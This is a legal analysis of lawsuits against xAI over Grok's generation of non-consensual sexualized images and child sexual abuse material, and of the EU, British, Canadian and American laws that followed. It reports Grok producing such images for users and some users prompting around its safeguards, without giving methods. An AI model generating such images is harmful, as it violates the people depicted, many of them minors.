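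Plaintiffs have good evidence that a safer design was possible, since three rival chatbots refused every request Reuters tried in January. Federal courts do not allow plaintiffs to use later repairs, such as xAI's January restrictions, to prove that a product was defective, because companies might then hesitate to fix things. Plaintiffs can still cite the restrictions to show that a safer design was feasible, if xAI disputes this.

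xAI could defend itself by arguing that abusers misused Grok. Misuse is a strong defense when nobody could have expected it, but companies are expected to plan for foreseeable misuse. xAI's privacy assessment had identified sexual exploitation as a risk before the surge, and people had publicly used Grok to undress women since the spring of 2025.

The plaintiffs also face legal obstacles. Product liability developed for physical goods that cause physical injuries, whereas Grok is software and much of the harm is emotional. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but other judges don't have to follow her on either point.

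Section 230 can also block product claims. In 2021, the appeals court that covers California allowed a design claim against Snapchat, brought after a fatal car crash, over a filter that displayed users' speed. But in 2025 it blocked a design claim against the dating app Grindr, because the proposed fix would have required the app to monitor messages between users. The claims against xAI are closer to the Snapchat case, since xAI could change what its model generates without monitoring users' messages to each other.

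### Ashley St. Clair's case

Ashley St. Clair was one of the first victims to sue. Her lawyers filed the case against xAI in a New York state court on January 15, and it moved to federal court "almost immediately", according to C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). She alleges that Grok sexualized real photographs of her, including one taken when she was 14, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. She also says she asked publicly and privately for the pictures to be removed, but xAI did not take them down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

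Much of the reported litigation since then has been about where she may sue. By January 20, Judge Andrew Carter had denied her an emergency order but told xAI to explain why she should not get an injunction. He also asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026).

xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas. It says that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York, and wants the dispute heard in Texas. In April she asked the court to throw out this lawsuit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

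The New York court ordered her own case transferred to Texas. She asked a federal appeals court for a writ of mandamus, a rarely granted order that would make the lower court reverse its decision. In July the New York judge refused to delay the transfer while she waited for a ruling, because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026)). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI asked the Texas court in August to let its lawsuit against her continue.

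Where the case is heard affects how much it costs her and which appeals court's precedents apply, including on Section 230. The terms of service do not determine whether xAI harmed her. xAI's lawsuit against her for suing also puts pressure on her to give up, even if the company's reading of the contract is correct.

### The January class action

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, but only if a judge agrees that their claims are similar enough. On January 23, a woman using the name Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against two xAI companies in federal court in San José, California. She alleged that xAI knew the technology could endanger women and girls but chose to "capitalize" on the demand for humiliating pictures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

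The case now has four plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three of them used X and say Grok altered their photographs in the first five days of January. One says Grok posted at least six altered pictures of her within two days. Another, a man, had posted a shirtless photograph and found two altered versions the next day. All three reported the pictures to X. The fourth alleges that a relative used Grok to sexualize photographs of her as a minor. Those pictures did not appear on X.

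xAI tried to learn the plaintiffs' names. On July 30, the judge allowed them to remain anonymous because they had reasonable fears of harm and retaliation, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. For people suing over sexual images, this ruling has great practical importance. Publishing their names would help strangers look for the pictures, and some victims would probably drop their claims instead.

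xAI also wanted to move the case to Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, which doesn't include Bastrop, where the company has its headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping", meaning that the company had chosen a court where it expected friendlier judges.

xAI argued that the three X users had each clicked a "Got it" button twice on notices about updated terms and had kept using their accounts. It added that three judges in the same California district had already enforced X's Texas clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens. One plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes.

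In late September, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to move the case or pause it for related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In August, another California judge had refused to send a Grok user's privacy lawsuit to Texas, finding that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not display xAI's terms clearly enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. St. Clair's loss in New York therefore does not decide other users' cases, because such disputes depend on which terms applied and what each user saw.

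A more basic limit on the Texas clause is that a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and many victims never used X or Grok. The fourth plaintiff apparently never did. The clause therefore gives xAI much less control over claims by people whose photographs someone else uploaded than over claims by its own customers.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to keep everyone in one class. A bikini picture in a public reply and a private sexual image of a child raise different legal questions. Some people in Grok's pictures consented, so the court would also need a way to exclude them. The plaintiffs could argue that the central question for everyone is whether xAI released Grok without adequate safeguards.

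### The Tennessee teenagers

Three teenagers from Tennessee, two of them still minors, sued the same two xAI companies on March 16, also in San José. They say that a man used xAI's technology to turn photographs of them into sexual images and videos, and that he traded some of them online for sexual material of other children. Police have arrested him, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms representing the teenagers.

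The firm wrote that he reached the technology "through an app on his phone", but did not name the app. If another company made the app, xAI could argue that that company should have checked the pictures. The teenagers could still argue that xAI's model generated the pictures and that xAI should have built safeguards into it.

One of their claims is under Masha's Law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026). This federal law lets people who were victims of certain sexual crimes as children sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. If a court certified a class of 1,000 victims and each received the fixed amount, xAI would owe

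1,000 × $150,000 = $150 million.

This claim may be hard to win. The teenagers will probably have to show that xAI itself committed one of the listed crimes, which usually requires knowledge. A company that knows abusers sometimes get past its filters does not necessarily know about a particular illegal picture. Because this is a civil claim, xAI could also invoke Section 230, and the court would then have to decide who provided the pictures. A claim that xAI designed Grok carelessly would not require the same proof of knowledge.

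Two more plaintiffs joined the lawsuit against xAI in July, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Jane Doe 4 alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her as a child. She says he chose Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". Jane Doe 5 alleges that an adult relative of a classmate used Grok on a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation. Police arrested and charged that man, but many of the images are still online.

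Jane Doe 4 also accuses xAI of hindering the investigation. She says xAI reported her case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in February but attached only the original, innocent photograph. When police asked for the generated images and for IP addresses that could have helped identify her stepfather, xAI allegedly did not respond.

If true, this is some of the most damaging evidence against xAI, because it concerns the company's own conduct after it discovered the abuse. It also fits Oregon's complaint that most of xAI's reports lacked essential details. But federal law lets the company decide much of what a report includes. Police also generally need a warrant before a company can give them the contents of a user's files, so the strength of the allegation depends partly on what kind of request the police sent. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

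The amended case also names Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs allege that the company released the model's first version knowing that the training data contained CSAM, and later weakened the second version's stronger protections after users complained. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it, and the plaintiffs say that many nudification apps rely on Stability AI's models. Stability AI did not respond to CyberScoop either. It can argue that other developers removed the safeguards, but xAI cannot say that about pictures from its own app.

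### Did xAI train Grok on CSAM?

A survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed another proposed class action against xAI in a California federal court in late August. She alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abusive images and then uses them to train the model further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. People have circulated images of her abuse online for more than 20 years. She believes xAI trained Grok on those images and on newer ones that AI generated from them.

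To show that the training data included the original images, she would need xAI's records or a copy of the data. To show that xAI reused Grok's output, she would need to know which generated pictures the company kept and whether it filtered them before training. Her complaint reportedly gives few details on either part of the claim.

The allegation is plausible. In 2023, Stanford researchers found CSAM in a large public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset's creators had collected links to pictures from across the internet without checking each one. xAI could have made the same mistake. Some of its workers told Business Insider they had encountered AI-generated CSAM on the job.

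None of this proves that such images were in Grok's training data. The Stanford study concerned a different dataset, and workers may have seen illegal pictures because their job was to remove them. Grok's ability to generate CSAM does not prove it either, because a model can combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult pornography.

If the survivor can prove her claim, Section 230 should help xAI very little, because she objects to xAI's internal use of the images, not to its publishing of users' posts. Blaming users would not help xAI much either, since users do not choose the training data.

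On November 11, Hutchinson summarized a Bloomberg feature on three sets of plaintiffs: this survivor, the Tennessee group and a Wisconsin woman. The Wisconsin woman alleges that someone used Grok on a photograph from her middle school graduation. It is unclear whether she has filed a separate lawsuit, so the feature may not add a case to the total. In August, *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (Chen, 2026) also described a woman taking legal action over images made from her childhood photographs. She may be one of the same plaintiffs.

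### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On July 14, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the suit as apparently the first an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced.

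xAI says that he broke its terms of service and designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. It wants money and a permanent court order against him. It also relies on an indemnification clause, in which users promise to cover the company's losses if their conduct gets it sued. xAI therefore wants him to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

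**How the lawsuit could help xAI.** If xAI proves that he worked hard to get around its filters, it will have an example of the misuse it blames for the abuse. The lawsuit also lets xAI present itself as a company that enforces its rules. xAI told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests.

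The rules xAI cites now explicitly ban "undressing or nudifying real persons". During the surge, the policy seems to have mainly prohibited pornographic depictions. The clearer rule helps xAI against people who break it now, but it can't show that people who requested bikini pictures in January were breaking the rules.

xAI's lawsuit could hurt the company. If one man's prompts could defeat the safeguards, as xAI says, victims can argue that the safeguards were too weak and that xAI should have expected others to try. Techdirt also finds it odd to sue someone for using a tool in a way the company had enabled, after Musk had publicly joined in the bikini trend.

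The request for repayment is awkward for xAI too, because it implies that victims might win money from the company. Companies often make such claims in case they lose, so the request is not an admission of liability. But xAI would have less reason to worry about the victims' lawsuits if it were confident that Section 230 blocked them.

The clause may not cover xAI's own negligence. Under Texas law, a company that wants someone else to pay for its negligence generally has to say so expressly and conspicuously in the contract. If a court found xAI had designed Grok carelessly, the man might not have to repay xAI for its share of the damages. He may also be unable to pay, since few individuals could cover a large judgment.

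If xAI won a contract claim against the user, it might recover some of its costs from him. It would still have to answer the victims' claims about Grok's design, because the victims are not parties to that contract.

Suing users is also a slow way to prevent abuse. By xAI's figures, there was about one known arrest for every 300 reports. Some reports may concern the same person, and many investigations are probably still open, so the share of reported people who are eventually arrested could be much higher. But arrests usually come after someone has made the pictures, while a working safeguard would stop Grok from generating them.

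## Which new laws followed, and would they have stopped it?

New laws in the EU, Britain and the United States cover some of what Grok did, but most would not have prevented the surge. Laws against making or sharing such images punish users afterward, and removal duties begin only once a picture is online. The EU's ban on nudification systems and Britain's ban on supplying nudification tools could have forced xAI to install safeguards before anyone made a request. But these bans probably don't cover the ordinary bikini pictures that made up much of the surge.

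### A test case

Suppose an adult woman posts a photograph on X of herself in a winter coat. A man she doesn't know tags Grok in a reply and asks for a picture of her in a transparent bikini. Without her consent, Grok posts a realistic image in which her breasts are visible through the fabric.

A law could apply when xAI offers the tool, when the man makes his request, when Grok generates the picture, when the picture appears in the thread, or when X leaves it there after she complains. The transparent fabric matters too, because some laws cover only exposed body parts, while others also cover parts that show through clothes.

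### What the EU ban forbids

The EU's ban is an amendment to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. It took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of two kinds of AI system:

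- **Intimate material:** systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in "sexually explicit activities". The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".
- **CSAM:** systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, with an exception for activities that national law permits, such as police work.

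A company that offers a dedicated nudifier breaks the ban because the system is intended to make such pictures. A company that offers a general-purpose tool like Grok breaks it only if two conditions are met. The forbidden material must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent this and correct observed or reported misuse.

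A general-purpose tool is therefore not illegal just because one determined user gets a nude picture out of it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

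xAI would have had a weak case under this test in January 2026. The public misuse since the previous spring made the outcome foreseeable, the Reuters tests showed that it was reproducible, and the rival chatbots' refusals are good evidence of the state of the art. But many of the pictures from those tests may have been too mild for the ban.

### Bikinis and private users under the EU ban

The preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. It excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed", so the ban does not cover an ordinary bikini picture, however humiliating. The ban is more likely to cover the picture of Maddie, the student whose bikini Grok replaced with dental floss at a stranger's request.

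The transparent bikini in the test case probably counts too, because it reveals the woman's breasts. xAI could argue that a breast behind fabric is not "exposed", but I doubt a court would accept that, because companies could then evade the ban by adding see-through cloth. The ban is too new for any court to have ruled on it.

The ban on use does not cover the man who asked for the picture if he did so in a personal, non-professional capacity, because it applies only to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude such people. His conduct is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize the sharing of some sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but its minimum rule covers only images manipulated to make someone appear to engage in sexually explicit activities. Countries can go further, as France already has.

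### Enforcing the EU ban

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for enforcing the ban against xAI, because the company builds both the chatbot and the model behind it. Grok's place inside X, a very large platform, leads to the same result. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order its withdrawal from the market. The limit on fines, as Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* (2026) reports, is

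maximum fine = the greater of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The AI Office can add daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover if a company ignores its orders.

National authorities are responsible for overseeing many of the smaller nudifiers, and in June one authority told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements were not fully defined. On December 3, the day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but these sites are the easiest cases because they exist to do what it prohibits. If they are still online in a few months, companies with general-purpose tools will have little reason to fear enforcement.

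The ban was controversial even among people who wanted to stop nudification. It was part of a package meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its rules. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported using that package for the ban, while Finland opposed anything that could delay the package. The digital rights network EDRi argued that lawmakers had rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi also objected that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

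AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published in April before lawmakers settled the text, called for protecting open-source AI developers who take reasonable precautions, because they can't control what people do with a model after downloading it. The final preamble partly does this, since how a developer releases a system affects which corrections count as reasonable. This would do little for xAI in Grok's case, because Grok runs on the company's own computers.

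### Britain: making and requesting an image

Parliament had banned the creation of fake intimate images in a law that received royal assent in June 2025, but ministers had not brought the ban into force when the surge began. The London law firm Wiggin reports in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) that some people accused the government of delay, and that the Grok controversy prompted it to act. The offenses took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

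The new offenses are in Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act. One is intentionally creating a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The other is requesting such an image, even if nobody makes it. A magistrates' court can impose up to six months in prison, a fine or both.

The offense of requesting an image seems written for someone who asks another person to make it. The man in the test case asked a machine, so the creation offense may fit him better. He also made his request in public, where other people could have acted on it, so prosecutors could try both charges.

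British law covers more near-nudity than the EU ban. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person is in an "intimate state" if her breasts, buttocks or genitals are visible through "wet or otherwise transparent clothing", or if only underwear covers them. The transparent bikini clearly counts, and so does lingerie. But the definition excludes what is "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", so a normal bikini probably doesn't count.

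### Britain: supplying the tool

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool that generates fake intimate images. The offense took effect on June 29 and carries up to three years in prison. Directors and managers are personally liable if they consented to or connived at their company's offense.

*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) traces the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls, published shortly before the surge, and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords. The ban was therefore not simply a reaction to Grok.

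The legal test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the company was supplying the tool for this use. A site that advertises undressing easily meets that test. xAI could say it supplies Grok for chatting and general photo editing. Prosecutors could reply that, by January 2026, anyone reading the public feed would have known what many people were using it for.

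If a court agreed with the prosecutors, xAI would have to prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images. The Reuters tests suggest that xAI would struggle to meet this demanding standard.

Jurisdiction is also a problem, because the offense covers acts abroad by British nationals and British companies, but xAI is American. Prosecutors would have to show that offering Grok to people in England counts as supplying it there. They could plausibly do so, but arresting an executive in the United States would be harder.

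### Britain: removal and chatbots

The same act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that ignoring an Ofcom decision about such images can also be a crime. The creation and request offenses are due to become "priority" offenses, so platforms will have to prevent the resulting images from appearing at all, not just remove them. After a conviction, courts will be able to order the images deleted, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

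None of this by itself closes the gap in the Online Safety Act for private chatbots. The new law lets ministers extend the act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. Fines could reach 10 percent of global revenue, but ministers have to use this power first. In October, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, still described the act as covering search engines and services where users share content.

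On March 18 the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred regulation. The Lords' proposal seems to have failed, since Osborne Clarke wrote in June that the final act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots.

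### Canada's Bill C-16

Canada already makes it a crime to share an intimate image without consent, but Parliament wrote that offense in 2014 with real recordings in mind. In December 2025 the government introduced Bill C-16, which would extend the offense to sexual deepfakes. It is unconfirmed whether the bill had become law by early December 2026.

Canadian lawmakers accepted an amendment that extends the offense to images of people shown "nearly nude". Images of people in the transparent bikini would almost certainly qualify, and many ordinary bikini pictures might. The offense could therefore be broader than its British equivalent, depending on how courts interpret "nearly".

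They rejected another amendment, which would have extended the bill to images that place someone in a humiliating context. The bill therefore offers little protection to a woman if Grok shows her bruised in ordinary clothes, or to a Muslim woman if Grok removes her hijab. Those pictures can hurt as much as a bikini picture. But a criminal law against humiliating images would be hard to apply consistently, and it could cover political cartoons, which often humiliate their targets deliberately.

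The offense covers sharing, so in the test case it would apply when the picture appears in the thread. The man is the obvious defendant. Prosecutors could also argue that xAI shared the picture, because its account posted it, but they would have to prove what the company knew about a reply that software generated in seconds.

### The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act

The United States had a federal law against sexual deepfakes before the surge. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. The criminal provisions took effect immediately.

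Platforms had another year to prepare for the removal duty, which began on May 19, 2026. Within 48 hours of a valid request from the person pictured or her representative, X must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties.

The law defines an intimate image narrowly, as one showing sexual acts, bodily fluids, or "uncovered" genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples. An ordinary bikini picture doesn't qualify. Prosecutors and defendants could dispute whether the transparent bikini does, since the fabric covers the woman but can be seen through. An AI-made picture must also look indistinguishable from a real one.

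The crime applies more clearly to the man than to the company, because it requires someone to publish the picture knowingly. He asked for it in a public thread, although Grok's account posted it. xAI would say that nobody there knew about this picture. The law also doesn't cover an image that someone makes in a private chat and keeps.

The DEFIANCE Act would add a federal right to sue over sexual deepfakes, with fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed it unanimously on January 13, 2026, during the surge, but its progress in the House since then is unconfirmed. The bill is aimed mainly at people who make, share or solicit these images, and it uses the same narrow definition of intimacy. A victim who sued xAI under it could also expect a dispute over Section 230.

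### State laws on the tools

Some American states have targeted the tools themselves. Minnesota's law is the most relevant to Grok, because xAI challenged it in court and failed in September to have it suspended. The bill first proposed in 2025 would have required companies to keep people in Minnesota from using nudification services, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each use. Penalties that large help explain why xAI sued.

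A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the sharing of sexual deepfakes. It also covers companies that keep serving a deepfake pornography site after receiving notice. California defines nudity by whether body parts are "visible", so an image of someone in a transparent bikini is more likely to count as nudity there than under federal law.

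California's law was in force for most of the surge, but it was not enough to make xAI stop Grok from undressing people in images. The company may have thought that bikini pictures were legal or that it would not be held responsible.

### Which laws would catch the picture

The table applies each law to the transparent bikini as if it had been in force at the time.

| Law | Who would be liable | Does the picture count? | Earliest point at which it applies |
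|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | xAI | Probably | When xAI offers Grok without adequate safeguards |
| British tool offense | xAI, and managers who consented | Yes, but Grok may not count as a nudification tool | When xAI supplies Grok |
| British creation and request offenses | The man | Yes | When he makes the request |
| Canada's Bill C-16 | Mainly the man | Almost certainly | When the picture appears in the thread |
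| Take It Down Act, criminal part | Mainly the man | Uncertain | When the picture appears in the thread |
| DEFIANCE Act | Mainly the man | Uncertain | When the woman sues |
| British removal duty | X | Yes | 48 hours after a report |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | X | Uncertain | 48 hours after a valid request |

If the bikini were opaque, Bill C-16 would be the only law in the table with a good chance of covering the picture. If the man had made the transparent version on Grok's website and never shared it, the EU ban and the British offenses could still apply, but the laws on sharing and removal could not.

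### Would they have stopped the surge?

The removal duties would have been far too slow. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate works out to about 11,400 sexualized images an hour, so in the time X had to remove one picture, Grok would have posted

48 × 11,400 ≈ 547,000

more. A removal duty is still worth having, since several women say that X ignored their reports or refused to act, but it limits how long a picture stays up and not how many Grok makes.

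Criminal laws against users might have deterred some people, and a few well-publicized arrests could have frightened others. But many users were out of reach, and police could not have investigated millions of pictures in three weeks.

The two bans on supplying the tool had the best chance of preventing the surge, because xAI would have had to consider them before it added image editing to public threads. Both would have given its lawyers a reason to object to the "Edit Image" button. Neither would have required xAI to block edits that put people in ordinary bikinis, but xAI might have blocked those too by rejecting every edit that made clothing more revealing, which is simpler than judging how transparent a piece of cloth is. Or it might have blocked only what the law required, which would not have stopped most of the surge.

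### Was the existing law enough?

Opponents of new legislation can point to many laws that already applied in January 2026. The DSA required X to assess Grok's risks. Data protection law covered making a picture as well as publishing it. Britain and the United States had made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes, and Britain could have brought its creation offense into force months earlier. On this view, governments had the laws they needed but failed to use them, and each new law lets them appear to be acting.

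The usual reply is that those laws covered users, platforms and published pictures, but not the tool that made the pictures. The British sharing offense, for example, does not treat the provider of an internet service as the person who shares an image, and the Online Safety Act did not cover most of what Grok made in private.

The reply is right about British content law but too sweeping about the law in general. Under a law from 2000, Canada's privacy commissioner found xAI responsible for the pictures, including those made on its own website and app. European regulators could reach the same conclusion under the GDPR. The new bans add a more specific rule that forbids companies from offering a tool that predictably undresses people unless it has adequate safeguards. A regulator can check whether a company has broken that rule without first working out who controlled the data or whether anyone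 shared the result.

But the new rule does not make regulators faster. Before the AI Office can fine xAI, it has to investigate and send the company preliminary findings. The Commission has not yet issued preliminary findings in its DSA case on Grok, after ten months. The office could restrict or withdraw a dangerous system, which would protect people sooner than a fine, but it would have to be willing to do that to a product with millions of users before it had all the evidence.
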